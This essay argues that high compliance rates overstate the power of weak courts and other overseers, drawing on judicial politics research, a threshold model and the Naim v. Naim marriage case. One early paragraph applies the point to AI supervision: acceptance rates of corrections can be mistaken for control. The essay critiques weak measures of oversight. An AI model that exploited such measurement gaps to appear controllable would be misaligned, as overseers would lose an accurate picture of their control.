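# Why High Compliance Rates Overstate the Power of Weak Courts and Other Overseers

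## What a compliance rate counts and why courts fear defiance

Courts in most countries can rule that the government has broken the law and order it to stop, pay, or do something it has failed to do. People who want to know whether such rulings matter often start by checking whether governments obey them. The usual measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of the orders courts actually issued that the government obeyed. John Roberts, the US chief justice, appealed to a record of compliance in the Supreme Court's *2024 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, writing that for several decades the decisions of the courts, "popular or not, have been followed".

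A court whose orders the government obeys nine times in ten may be strong, or its judges may be good at predicting what the government will tolerate and order little else. In the second case, a selection effect distorts the compliance rate, because the observed cases are not a fair sample of all the relevant cases. The count omits orders that the government would have refused, since the judges never issued them.

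People who supervise AI systems face the same problem. They can easily count the share of their corrections that a system accepts and mistake it for control. A supervisor who rarely objects, or who objects only when the system will readily comply, can report a high acceptance rate.

### Why judges depend on the people they rule against

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic account of a court's weakness in *The Federalist 78* (1788), one of the essays written to win support for the proposed US Constitution. He observed that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help "even for the efficacy of its judgments". Hamilton concluded that the judiciary is the weakest of the three branches and can never successfully attack either of the others. He therefore argued that judges should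 have permanent tenure, so that they would at least be secure in their posts.

US federal courts depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders. A judge can hold a person who disobeys in contempt and impose a fine or a jail term, but the US Marshals, who make the arrest and see that the fine is collected, belong to the Department of Justice, which is part of the executive branch. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, a study of how federal courts deal with disobedient agencies, Parrillo (2018) points out that a statute obliges the marshals to carry out all federal court orders and that they do so routinely. A president who called them off would set off a constitutional crisis, and Parrillo thinks a president would take that risk only over something of extreme personal importance. That is reassuring for most lawsuits against agencies, which concern such things as overdue pollution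 rules, but much less so for the few disputes in which a check on the president would matter most.

Judges have also been reluctant to test the limits of their authority. Parrillo's team searched thousands of opinions and docket sheets and found that contempt proceedings against federal agencies or officials began about once a week. Judges held agencies in contempt in about eighty of the cases the team found. On thirteen occasions, judges tried to fine an agency or set a schedule of fines, and a higher court or similar body blocked them, sometimes with only hours to spare. The exceptions were three tiny fines that nobody appealed. The higher courts nearly always relied on reasons specific to the case, and so avoided saying whether such fines are lawful.

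Parrillo thinks this avoidance is deliberate. The threat keeps some force only as long as the question stays open, and the shame of a contempt finding deters officials even when no penalty follows. According to a report he quotes, top managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat of contempt seriously and personally, "even though the threat is not real".

Not every judge has thought this caution wise. *Carousel Contempt*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes *Land v. Dollar*, a case in which senior officials had disobeyed a court. Justice Robert Jackson warned his Supreme Court colleagues against seeming indifferent to official disobedience, and thought delay would make the bad example worse. The majority still found grounds to stall the penalties, and the parties then settled.

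*Efficacious judging on apex courts* (Epstein and Knight, 2018), a survey of how judges on the highest courts try to get their rulings respected, helps explain what the majority may have had to fear from a confrontation. It discusses the political scientists Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg's point that politicians who ignore a perfectly clear order expose the court's lack of power. A judge who expects resistance therefore has a reason to write vaguely, because it is harder to show that anyone has broken a vague order.

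Governments can also retaliate against courts. Boris Yeltsin, angry that Russia's constitutional court could check him, suspended it in 1993, and the judges did not resume work for nearly two years. Hungary's legislature refused to reappoint many of the constitutional court's original members, which Epstein and Knight attribute to the court's activism. The danger is not confined to new democracies. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes recent efforts in several established democracies to limit judicial independence after unwelcome rulings, and finds that courts sometimes lose that independence when the other branches are determined enough.

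Judges do not foresee all of this correctly. Epstein and Knight point out that if judges did, open clashes between courts and governments would hardly ever occur, yet they occur regularly. Judges misread what politicians want or how far they will go, and some knowingly take the risk because they do not see a failed ruling as a great disaster. So the record of almost any court will contain some defied orders, which show only that the judges' caution was imperfect, not that the record is complete.

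### The stages of a dispute

A court order comes late in a dispute. In one case, which Parrillo mentions in a footnote, recipients of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, sued to make the Department of Health and Human Services give clearer notices when it denied them benefits. They won, and the department eventually complied. A compliance rate counts this as one obeyed order. But a lot had to happen before the court issued that order, and a different dispute might have dropped out at any step and never been counted.

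There has to be a violation before there is a court order to count. But a court can have an effect before anyone brings a case, since officials who expect a judge to stop them may not try. Hamilton noticed that legislators who foresee trouble from the courts are compelled "to qualify their attempts", and he thought this influenced the character of government more than most people realised. Advance obedience is good conduct by officials who expect to be corrected otherwise. It is part of what a strong court achieves, but a compliance rate omits it because it produces no order.

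Then someone has to complain. The Medicare recipients did, but people who expect to lose, or to win and get nothing, may not. Staton and Moore (2010), in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics*, quote the human rights scholar Beth Simmons, who argues that where courts lack insulation from politics, judges are unlikely to hear cases against their political benefactors, and victims who expect a case to be futile may avoid the courts. A country with an intimidated judiciary could therefore have few lawsuits against the government and very little recorded defiance.

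A dispute can lead to a ruling only if a court takes the case. Some courts have a discretionary docket, meaning they choose their cases. The US Supreme Court, for example, picks nearly all of its cases from many more requests. Other courts have mandatory jurisdiction and must decide the cases that litigants properly bring. The Medicare suit began in a federal trial court, which has little freedom to turn a case away because it looks troublesome. The more choice judges have at this stage, the more easily they can avoid ruling on a dispute they expect to end in defiance.

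Next, the judges have to rule against the government. In 1942 the Supreme Court was considering whether a military commission could try a group of captured Nazi saboteurs. As Parrillo recounts, the attorney general told two of the justices he was "apprehensive" that President Roosevelt would execute the men whatever the Court did, and one of the two told the other justices. The Court did not halt the proceedings. This does not prove the warning decided the case, since the justices may well have believed the commission was lawful. But the Court gave the president no order to defy, and a record of compliance with court orders cannot show whether judges gave way out of fear or agreed with the government.

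After finding a violation, a court must still decide what remedy to order. According to Parrillo, judges dealing with agencies often hold back at this stage, either declining to set hard deadlines or setting them and then repeatedly extending them. This restraint is partly justified, because a judge cannot easily tell whether an agency is honest when it says it lacks money and staff, and a rushed rule may be a bad one. In the Medicare case, Judge Jack Weinstein spent six years modifying and clarifying his orders before the department complied, and he remarked at the end that there is almost always stonewalling in such cases.

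The government can obey or defy a court only after the court issues an order, and the compliance rate counts only whether it then obeys. A better base for judging a court would be every occasion on which it could have objected, whether or not it did. Nobody keeps a list of those occasions, but orders are public and numbered, which is surely one reason people count orders.

### What counts as obeying

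Even the last step is harder to score than it looks. In *Compliance* (2013), Diana Kapiszewski and Matthew Taylor set out one framework for measuring how far public authorities adhere to judicial rulings and another for explaining why they do. They separate the two tasks because each has its own problems of inference. A researcher has to establish what the authorities did before asking what caused it. They also note that compliance can affect judges' later decisions and a court's independence and power. If defiance this year makes judges more careful next year, the compliance rate may rise while the court gets weaker.

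In the plainest sense, compliance means doing what the order requires. Kingsbury, writing about international law, objects that the term has no such neutral meaning and that its definition depends on a prior theory of what law is. Even without that broader claim, someone who sees a judgment as a command to one defendant will score a case differently from someone who sees it as a statement of the law for everybody.

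Several US agencies, for example, regularly obey the order in the case they lost but decline to follow the court's view of the law in other cases, a practice lawyers call nonacquiescence. Parrillo treats this as separate from disobedience and notes that it has a substantial claim to legitimacy. On the narrow definition, such an agency complies in full, even though it still treats everyone who did not sue as it did before.

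Partial and delayed compliance are also hard to classify. A researcher would have recorded the Medicare case as a failure after three years and a success after seven. An agency that does four of the five things a court ordered could be counted either way. The classification also depends on how the court writes its orders. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights lists specific steps and monitors each of them, whereas the European Court of Human Rights has mostly identified the violation and let the state decide how to remedy it. The same conduct by the same government could look like partial compliance under the first system and adequate compliance under the second.

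Officials can also comply in form only. In 2010 a federal judge barred the US Interior Department from enforcing a halt to deepwater oil drilling, and the department soon imposed a new halt. The judge held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him. *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Jewell*, the Cato Institute's brief against that reversal, argues that if only the explicit text of an injunction binds the government, officials can rename a forbidden rule and go on enforcing it. Cato was arguing for one side, and there are reasons not to punish officials for doing what the judge's order did not explicitly forbid, but the risk it describes is real. Defiance is a refusal to carry out an order, whether open or disguised as compliance, and people who calculate compliance rates may well count the disguised kind as obedience.

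Vague orders make compliance rates even harder to interpret, though they don't always make the court look stronger. *Rational Remedies* (2019) looks at judges who must bring states into line with international obligations without knowing exactly how a state should do it. Such judges may choose flexible wording so that people with local knowledge can work out how to comply, even though this reduces the pressure to do so. A poor result is then "not necessarily a clear signal of weak judicial institutions". Because judges may also write vaguely to hide weakness, as Staton and Vanberg describe, a researcher with only the text of an order would struggle to tell which motive was behind it.

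### Compliance and power

An overseer is any person or body entitled to review and correct another's conduct. Its power is how much that conduct differs from what it would be if the overseer did not exist. Compliance is whether the conduct matches the overseer's order, and it can be perfect even when the overseer has no power. A court that orders a ministry to do what it was about to do anyway gets perfect compliance without changing the ministry's conduct.

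Staton and Moore reach a similar conclusion by dividing judicial power into autonomy, the extent to which decisions reflect the judges' sincere view of the law, and effectiveness, the ability to make parties carry out decisions they disagree with. A powerful court needs both. Governments ignore the honest rulings of an autonomous court that lacks effectiveness. A court may appear effective without autonomy, but in the extreme case its judges are either lackeys or practising what Staton and Moore call "strategic prudence to the same effect". They add that obedience is evidence of effectiveness only where the government would have preferred to defy the court. Compliance figures seldom meet that condition.

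Their definition concerns a court's capacities, and it fits less well with effects that don't come from a ruling. *Rethinking Supreme Court power in the study of judicial impact* (2021) argues that scholars have confused power with impact, and that a court can have an impact that no direct power relationship explains. In those terms, some of the difference a court makes would count as impact rather than power. The comparison with a world without the court includes both, but it is much harder to measure.

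So a rate may be high for at least four reasons:

- The government agreed anyway. It would have done the same without the order, or did not much mind losing.
- The government fears the court, or fears what would follow from disobeying it, such as public shame or the anger of voters.
- The court avoided the hard cases, by declining them or by ruling for the government.
- The order asked for little, so that obeying was cheaper than a fight.

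Only fear of the court is evidence of its power, and even then the compliance rate can mislead. If officials fear a court enough to behave well before it rules, the disputes that still reach judgment will tend to be the ones they care about most. Officials might therefore defy such a court more often than a timid one.

A single compliance record can also reflect different reasons for obeying. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found that US federal agencies generally comply with the Supreme Court, though sometimes in self-interested ways, and explained their responses by the advantages and disadvantages of the alternatives open to them. An agency that weighs its options this way will obey when defiance would do it serious harm, but also when obedience requires little of it. The finding is therefore evidence of high compliance, but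 it doesn't show how agencies would have responded had the Court ordered more. To learn that, one has to examine the earlier stages, looking at the complaints the judges turned away and what the winning side originally asked for.

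## How avoiding defiance raises the compliance rate in theory

Disputes that drop out before judgment can turn a very poor compliance record into a good one. *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel, 2013) shows this with an invented example involving an international court, which can rule against a government but cannot force it to obey. The government has a hundred occasions to honour its obligations and violates them on ninety. If the court ruled against it in all ninety cases, it would obey in five and defy the court in eighty-five. People who might sue can often tell when the government would defy a ruling, and they drop eighty of those eighty-five cases, so ten reach the court. Five of the ten are cases in which the government would defy a ruling. The judges recognise four of these and find for the government. They rule against it in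 the other six cases, and it obeys five of those six rulings.

The government complied with five of the six rulings against it, a compliance rate of 83%. The court doesn't look timid, since the government lost six of its ten cases. But the court corrected only five of ninety violations, or less than 6%. If everyone had sued and the judges had always ruled against the government, the government would have defied eighty-five rulings.

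More than half of the improvement in the compliance rate comes from the plaintiffs. If nobody held back, the rate would be about 6%. Once the plaintiffs dropped their hopeless cases, it would be 50%, even if the judges ruled against the government every time. The judges' own caution raises it to 83%. A court whose judges never held back could therefore still have a flattering compliance rate, because its plaintiffs were cautious. If the plaintiffs had instead dropped eighty of the ninety cases at random, the court would have heard far fewer cases, but the government would still have obeyed only about 6% of its rulings.

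Suppose a second government would obey in forty-five of the ninety cases, and that plaintiffs and judges are just as good at spotting the hopeless ones. Almost no hopeless case gets through, so the compliance rate is about 99%, compared with 83% for the first government. The rates rank the two governments correctly, but they greatly understate the difference between them, since the second is nine times as willing to obey.

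According to Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, the president of the International Court of Justice said in 2018 that compliance with its judgments was "nearly total", apart from some delays. That may be a fair description of the judgments. The example above shows only that a court can have such a record even if states ignore their obligations most of the time. Not every weak court has a good record, though. *Rational Remedies* describes compliance with international courts as far from perfect, with states routinely delaying and sometimes ignoring an order completely. Avoidance can raise a weak court's compliance rate only if plaintiffs or judges practise it well.

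### A threshold for ruling

Carrubba and Gabel assume in their example that the judges are cautious. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows where that caution could come from and how it affects the compliance rate. Its payoffs are taken from the longer model in the same article.

Suppose a court gains B when it rules against the government and the government obeys. It loses C when the government defies it, because open defiance damages its standing. If it finds for the government, or declines to rule, it gains and loses nothing. Let p be the chance that the government would obey. Ruling against the government is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is more than nothing only when

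p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the court's threshold, t. If defiance hurts the court four times as much as obedience helps it, t is 0.8, and the court rules only when it thinks the chance of obedience is above 80%.

Every order that such a court issues has a chance of obedience above t, so its expected compliance rate is also above t, however weak the court is. The court rules less often when the government is more defiant, but the expected rate stays above the threshold as long as the judges estimate p correctly and issue at least some orders.

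The expected compliance rate depends on how p varies. Suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the government is as likely to be very stubborn as very compliant. The court then rules on a share 1 − t of occasions, and its expected compliance rate is (1 + t)/2, halfway between the threshold and certainty. The table compares three courts that face the same government.

| Per 100 occasions | Bold court | Middling court | Timid court |
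|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of defiance | C = B/4 | C = B | C = 4B |
| Threshold t | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Orders the court issues | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Orders the government obeys | 48 | 37.5 | 18 |
| Orders the government defies | 32 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Compliance rate | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The timid court has by far the highest compliance rate, but it secures only 0.18 obeyed orders per occasion, against 0.48 for the bold one. The exact figures depend on the even spread, but the same pattern holds for other spreads. Raising the threshold removes the orders least likely to be obeyed, so the average chance of compliance among the rest cannot fall, and the number of obeyed orders cannot rise.

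The timid court may be wise to hold back. If it behaved like the bold one, it would issue sixty more orders, of which the government would obey thirty and defy thirty, and thirty acts of open defiance might ruin it. Restraint may also help in the long term. Staton and Moore describe the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg's argument that new courts often announce a principle while asking for little at first, so that obedience gradually becomes a convention. This may well work, but a compliance rate from the court's early years would not show whether a government used to obeying undemanding orders will also obey demanding ones.

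Very different governments can also produce the same compliance rate. A government might have a 5% chance of obeying on ninety-five occasions in a hundred and a 90% chance on the other five. The timid court rules only on those five and can expect a compliance rate of 90%, the same as with the government in the table. Yet averaged over all occasions, the chance of obedience is about 9% for this government and 50% for the one in the table. The court's records would differ only in showing five orders instead of twenty, and a researcher who did not know the number of occasions could not use that difference to tell the two governments apart.

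### Why governments still defy cautious courts

A cautious court should expect some defiance. Two of the timid court's twenty orders fail even though its judges made no mistake. They knowingly accepted a small risk of defiance with each order.

Judges also get the odds of compliance wrong, as Epstein and Knight point out. Dyevre (2019), in *Uncertainty and international adjudication*, analyses this problem for international courts using two terms from medical testing. A false positive occurs when the judges expect a state to comply and it defies them. A false negative occurs when they back down although the state would have complied, and Dyevre calls the result "lost justice".

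Judges find out about the first kind of mistake but seldom about the second. Dyevre points out that any state welcomes a ruling in its favour, so judges learn little from its reaction about how it would have responded to a defeat. Excessive caution can therefore last a long time, and judges cannot detect it from the compliance rate. If the timid court in the table underestimates every chance of obedience by 0.1, it issues only ten orders and its compliance rate rises to 95%. If it overestimates every chance by 0.2, it issues forty orders and the rate falls to 80%, although the government obeys thirty-two orders instead of eighteen.

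A good record of compliance can lead judges to underestimate the risk of defiance, and Dyevre thinks this is often the main reason they do. Like outside observers, they mistake obedience in the cases they thought safe for a sign that they can safely rule on harder ones. One case Dyevre cites is *Campbell v. Zimbabwe*. In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation, ruled against Zimbabwe over its expropriation of land. Two years later the member states suspended the tribunal by leaving it without a quorum.

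A government that would obey a ruling still prefers to win the case, Dyevre notes, so it may threaten defiance as a bluff. Bluffing is risky because a government that backs down loses credibility abroad, and voters may punish leaders who promised to stand firm. But a successful bluff barely changes the compliance rate. In Carrubba and Gabel's example, if a bluff made the judges give up one order that the government would have obeyed, the rate would fall only from 83% to 80%.

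Some courts can see the reaction to a ruling before it becomes final. At the European Court of Human Rights, a chamber of judges decides a case first, and the larger Grand Chamber can then rehear it. In a case Dyevre discusses, a chamber ruled in 2009 against crucifixes in Italian state schools, which caused an unusually intense backlash in Italy. In 2011 the Grand Chamber found for Italy. Its judges may have been responding to the backlash, or they may simply have thought the chamber had the law wrong. Either way, Italy no longer had an order to defy, so a researcher counting compliance with final judgments would leave this dispute out.

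Judges sometimes rule even when they expect defiance. The threshold model leaves out anything they might lose by keeping quiet. Dyevre suggests that a court that defers to a state despite a clear violation may lose standing with other states. If this loss is D, the threshold falls to (C − D)/(B + C), and the court should always rule if D is at least as large as C. A court with C = 4B and D = 3B has a threshold of 0.2. It will issue as many orders as the bold court in the table and have the same 60% compliance rate, though defiance hurts it as much as it hurts the timid court.

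Judges may also be thinking about the next government. Staton and Moore describe research by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke on why Argentina's Supreme Court challenged the military junta in the early 1980s, even in cases about unlawful detention. She argues that judges who think a government is about to fall may rule against it in the hope of keeping their posts under the next one. Such judges have less reason to care whether the outgoing government obeys. *Courting Conflict*, which models clashes between courts and governments in Latin America, even suggests that judges may have to invite political conflict to build a powerful court, which would mean that some courts with poor compliance records are getting stronger.

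A high court also doesn't start all of its conflicts with the other branches. Strayhorn (2023) points out in *Lower Courts in Interbranch Conflict* that lower courts move first in these disputes and may shape them before a high court intervenes. By then, the high court may no longer be able to stay out quietly.

How to interpret a rare act of defiance depends on why the judges ruled. If they ruled because they thought the government would obey, they considered the cases they avoided riskier. Defiance in a case they thought safe is therefore a reason to expect less compliance in the avoided cases too. One defied order in twenty would be weak evidence of this, since the timid court should expect two. Five defied orders would suggest that its judges had badly misread the government.

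When judges instead rule on principle, whatever the consequences, their cases are closer to a random draw from all the occasions. The draw isn't quite random, since judges probably take a stand on matters the government also cares about. Still, a handful of such rulings may be better evidence of how the government would treat a bold court than hundreds of careful ones.

### When a strong court has the worse record

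Neither the example nor the threshold model allows for advance obedience, which can bias the compliance rate the other way.

Carrubba and Gabel's full model includes a version of this. A government deciding whether to break a rule compares the certain burden of keeping it with three possible outcomes of breaking it: nobody sues; someone sues, but other governments sympathise enough to let it ignore the ruling; or it loses and has to obey, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept the rule. The government therefore breaks the rule only when keeping it would be burdensome. If defeat becomes more likely, the government should keep the rule in some of these cases too, leaving violations only where obedience is most burdensome. Staton and Moore, discussing an earlier version of the model, make the similar point that states facing a powerful court still commit violations, but only in circumstances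 that all the parties tacitly treat as outside the bargain.

A hypothetical government would violate its obligations on ninety occasions in a hundred if there were no court. With a strong court, it behaves on eighty of those ninety because it expects to lose. It goes ahead with the other ten, which concern matters it regards as vital. Each time, people sue and the court rules against the government, which obeys five of the ten rulings. The compliance rate is 50%, far below the 83% in Carrubba and Gabel's example, yet this court has changed the government's conduct on eighty-five occasions. The court in their example corrected five violations. Even if fear of that court explained all ten occasions on which the government behaved, it would have made a difference on only fifteen.

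A strong court can still have a good compliance record. If a government would obey any order, the rate will be 100% and will accurately reflect the court's power. The violations that occur despite deterrence may also be easy to correct. Carrubba and Gabel mention scholars who think that most noncompliance with international courts comes from misunderstandings and errors in carrying out rulings. Where that is true, a strong court deters deliberate violations and mostly hears cases about honest mistakes, which a government has little reason to defend. Officials may also break a rule to benefit from the months before a judge stops them, and then obey promptly. The compliance rate understates a court's power only when the government is especially determined in the disputes that remain.

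The two biases can also affect the same court. Its reputation may deter ordinary violations while its judges avoid the few highly contentious cases that remain, and the resulting compliance rate could be almost anything. So discounting every high rate would be the wrong way to correct for selection.

### What an empty docket could mean

A court that issues no orders against the government has no compliance rate, because there are no orders to obey or defy. In the threshold model, this happens when the chance of obedience never rises above t, so the judges never risk issuing one. Under advance obedience, it happens when officials never do anything they expect the court to forbid. It would also happen if the government had no wish to break the law, and the court's records would look the same in all three cases.

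Most courts hear some cases against the government, but many hear none of a particular kind. If a court has issued a thousand orders about pensions, all obeyed, and none about the secret police, its record does not show whether the secret police obey the law or are beyond the court's reach.

Evidence from outside the court's records could help to tell these stories apart:

- **The government's conduct.** Auditors, journalists and human rights monitors can count violations that never became lawsuits. If there are many and the docket is still empty, the court is probably weak. If there are few, the court may be deterring them, or the government may not want to commit them.
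- **What injured people did.** Lawyers who tell their clients that suing is pointless are evidence of weakness, especially if they expect the government to ignore a judgment. Quick settlements on good terms suggest that officials expected to lose and then to have to obey.
- **What officials considered.** Draft policies and internal legal advice may show that ministers dropped a plan because they expected the court to block it. This is the most direct evidence of advance obedience, but governments rarely publish it.
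- **What happens when the court changes.** If a court loses jurisdiction over some subject and violations increase, it was probably deterring them. The comparison is seldom clean, because governments tend to attack courts when much else is changing too, as in Russia when Yeltsin suspended the constitutional court in 1993.

The second and third kinds of evidence matter most when violations are few, because the number of violations alone does not show whether the government was deterred or would have obeyed the law anyway.

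Compliance figures still have some use alongside such evidence. Staton and Moore call it fallacious to infer power from compliance alone, but they think ignoring compliance would be just as bad. Frequent defiance of a court's orders shows that the court cannot compel obedience in those cases, though it may still have a deterrent effect elsewhere.

### What a court without enforcement can achieve

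A court that cannot enforce its rulings may still change how governments behave, and Carrubba and Gabel built their full model to work out how much. In the model, several governments have made an agreement, for example to lower their trade barriers. Each gains b when a partner lowers its barriers and bears a political cost c for lowering its own. If two governments both keep the agreement, each gets b − c. If only one cheats, it gets b and the other gets −c. If both cheat, they get nothing. As long as c is smaller than b, both do better when they both keep the agreement than when they both cheat, but each would gain even more by cheating alone. They are held to the agreement by the threat that the others will retaliate later.

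But c changes over time, and only the government that bears it knows its size. An approaching election or a surge of cheap imports can push c above b. The governments would then prefer, as a group, to excuse the breach. But if they excuse every breach, all of them will claim hardship, and if they punish every breach, they will have a trade war whenever c is high for one of them.

A court eases this problem without having any force of its own. A lawsuit draws attention to a breach that other governments might have missed, and those governments file briefs supporting one side or the other. The accused government decides how much effort to put into its defence, including private negotiations that the judges don't see. Persuading the other governments takes so much effort that only a government whose compliance costs really are high finds it worthwhile, so the others can tell hardship from cheating.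 The judges use the briefs to assess whether the government would obey, and rule against it if that seems likely enough. If the government has not persuaded the others and still refuses to obey, they stop keeping the bargain with it for a set number of rounds. It must keep its own side during those rounds before normal cooperation resumes.

Carrubba and Gabel conclude that such a court does increase compliance with the agreement. It prevents some of the trade wars, and it makes the agreement more stable because a government in real difficulty can break a rule without causing the agreement to collapse. The participants are usually better off with the court than without it, except when they had little temptation to cheat anyway. If an overseer's power is the difference it makes to conduct, this court may have considerable power.

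However, the court's power extends only as far as the governments' common interest. The judges in the model want to apply the rules more widely than the governments do, but they fail because nobody will punish a state for ignoring a ruling that the group would rather not enforce. Carrubba and Gabel allow that this limit could shift over time. Rulings might change a country's politics and so what its government wants, or judges might find a form of cooperation that the governments hadn't thought of. The model, though, holds the governments' preferences fixed.

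The compliance rate cannot show whether a court is limited in this way. Governments might obey the same rulings because they feel bound by the law or because they expect other governments to punish them if they don't. Carrubba and Gabel call this observational equivalence. This problem is separate from selection, and they argue that it remains however often governments obey.

The briefs that governments file offer a way around this problem. If a court depends on other governments to punish defiance, it should rule against a government more often when more of them file briefs against that government, and those rulings should do more to change policy. Judges who were sure of obedience would have less reason to care which governments had taken sides, though they might still find the arguments in the briefs persuasive.

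## Cases declined and remedies kept narrow in the court record

The models of cautious courts assume that judges hold back when they expect defiance. Showing that real judges do so is harder, because a judge who avoids a case out of fear has good reason to give a different explanation. But a few judges have admitted in published opinions that they could not enforce what the plaintiff wanted, and others left memoranda and voting records that historians have since read. A court's later conduct can also cast doubt on the reason it gave at the time. Much of this evidence concerns the US Supreme Court, whose justices often leave their papers to public archives.

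### Ways to avoid a ruling

Justiciability is the set of rules that settle whether a dispute is fit for a court to decide at all. US federal judges apply several such rules, and the Supreme Court can also turn most cases away without giving a reason:

- Standing requires the person suing to have suffered an injury from the conduct they complain about. A court that finds no standing avoids saying whether the conduct was lawful.
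- Ripeness requires the dispute to have developed far enough. It lets a court avoid judging a policy that the government has announced but not yet applied to the plaintiff.
- Mootness ends a case once the plaintiff has nothing left to gain from it, so a court can avoid judging a practice that has stopped affecting that person.
- The political question doctrine leaves some matters, including parts of foreign policy, entirely to the elected branches. A court can use it to avoid a whole subject, whoever sues.
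- Refusal of review is the simplest method. The Supreme Court rejects most petitions for certiorari, the usual request that it hear a case. The lower court's decision stands, and the justices avoid taking any position on it.

These rules have ordinary legal justifications. The US Constitution gives federal courts power only over "Cases" and "Controversies", so they cannot advise Congress on a pending bill (Dorf 2006, *Chief Justice Roberts Advocates the Passive Virtues*).

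Judges also use rules for declining cases when they seem unlikely to be worried about defiance. A review in The New Republic of *Playing It Safe*, Lisa Kloppenberg's book attacking judicial avoidance, describes a suit by the group Defenders of Wildlife over US government projects abroad. Two members said the projects threatened animals they had a professional interest in seeing. The Supreme Court found that neither had definite plans to visit the animals, so it never decided whether the Endangered Species Act applied overseas. In another case, an Arizona state employee challenged a law making English the state's official language, but she left her job before the case reached the Supreme Court, which dismissed it as moot. Neither account suggests that the justices expected officials to disobey them.

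### The Virginia marriage case

*Naim v. Naim* arose from Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924, which forbade white people to marry anyone who was not white. In June 1952 Ham Say Naim, a Chinese sailor, married Ruby Elaine Naim, a white woman, in North Carolina, which banned marriages between white and Black people but not between white and Asian people. They went back to Virginia to live and soon separated. In 1953 she asked a court in Portsmouth to end the marriage because of adultery or, failing that, because of the racial ban. The judge annulled it under the ban.

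The annulment threatened Ham Say Naim's application for an immigrant visa, which depended on his marriage to an American. According to Wallenstein's *Race, Marriage, and the Law of Freedom* (1994), his immigration lawyer, David Carliner, had his own reasons for wanting to test the law. Carliner argued that the ban violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Virginia's highest court disagreed in 1955, and Carliner appealed to the US Supreme Court.

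The timing was terrible because Southern politicians were organising resistance to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court had held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Opponents of the ruling warned that mixed schools would lead to mixed marriages. *Deciding on Doctrine* (Schoff 2009) cites polls from the period in which over 90% of white Americans opposed interracial marriage, even outside the South.

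Some of Naim's natural allies therefore held back. *Principled Expediency* (Dorr 1998), a history of the case based on the justices' papers, reports that Philip Elman, a lawyer in the US solicitor general's office, thought the ban clearly unconstitutional. But he and the solicitor general agreed that the case was too controversial for the federal government to support. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that had won *Brown*, also stayed out, and its chief lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, disliked the timing. Carliner delayed filing so that the case would not reach the justices before October 1955. In Carrubba and Gabel's example, much of the compliance rate that makes a court look powerful is due to cautious plaintiffs, and here lawyers were being cautious before any justice had read the papers.

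The justices had avoided the same subject a year earlier. Alabama had convicted Linnie Jackson, a Black woman, over her relationship with a white man, and in November 1954 the Supreme Court refused to review her case. Jackson went to prison. The Court had been free to reject her petition, but Naim's case came under its mandatory jurisdiction, which meant that federal law required the justices to decide the appeal if it raised a substantial federal question.

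In November 1955, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide *Naim v. Naim*. In an unsigned order, the justices said the record was inadequate about the couple's ties to Virginia when they married and when they returned. They set aside the Virginia judgment and told the state's high court to return the case to Portsmouth.

In *Naim v. Naim* (1956), the Supreme Court of Virginia refused to reopen the case and said it would "adhere to" its decision. The judges replied that nobody had disputed the important facts, that the record was adequate, and that state law gave them no way to revisit a case they had finally decided. The *Richmond News Leader* praised them for having "interposed" against the U.S. Supreme Court, using the word for a state's supposed right to block federal action. But the *Richmond Times-Dispatch*, as Wallenstein recounts, insisted that the judges had not defied anyone and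 had lacked the legal means to comply.

Carliner asked the justices to take the case back and hear argument, pointing out that Virginia's high court had now failed to comply with their mandates three times. They declined in March 1956, leaving the annulment and the ban in place. In its two-sentence decision, *Naim v. Naim* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that Virginia's response "leaves the case devoid of a properly presented federal question".

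A count of how often states obeyed the Court's constitutional rulings would omit this case, because the justices never held the ban unconstitutional and Virginia had no such ruling to obey or defy. The count would therefore miss both the Court's avoidance and the defiance of Virginia's judges, who had refused only a procedural instruction. A researcher who included procedural orders could find the refusal, but might well consider the matter closed because the Supreme Court treated it that way.

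The Court left the constitutionality of interracial marriage bans undecided for another eleven years. In *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964), it struck down a law against interracial couples living together but avoided ruling on marriage bans. Virginia had meanwhile convicted Richard and Mildred Loving for marrying each other. The state's high court upheld its ban in their case in 1966, treating the outcome of *Naim* as the Supreme Court's tacit acceptance of such laws. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

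### What the justices told one another

The justices' papers leave little doubt that politics influenced the outcome. According to Dorr, Justice Harold Burton's law clerk advised that "it would be wise judicial policy to duck this question for a time". The clerks of Justice John Marshall Harlan and Chief Justice Earl Warren had similar worries. Burton's and Warren's clerks still recommended hearing the case, as did Justice William Douglas's. Burton's clerk said they could not "be honest and say that the claim is insubstantial". Harlan's clerk saw the same problem but recommended dismissal.

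On 4 November 1955 Justice Felix Frankfurter read his colleagues a memorandum about a conflict between "moral and technical legal considerations". He thought the moral considerations far outweighed the technical ones. He warned that a ruling against Virginia's ban on interracial marriage would make it very much harder to enforce *Brown II*, the school desegregation order the Court had issued that May. Wallenstein found a copy of the memorandum in Justice Harlan's papers and credited it to Harlan. Dorr found two more copies, one with a handwritten note by Frankfurter that he had read it at the justices' conference.

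Frankfurter's fear differs from the one in the threshold model because he worried less about whether Virginia would obey a ruling on marriage than about whether the South would obey the ruling on schools. The model should therefore include, in the harm from defiance, the damage that a new order might do to orders the court has already issued. Judges can also protect the compliance rate in one area of law by avoiding cases in another. A researcher who studied only the school cases would see any benefit from this avoidance but miss the harm to Naim and the Lovings.

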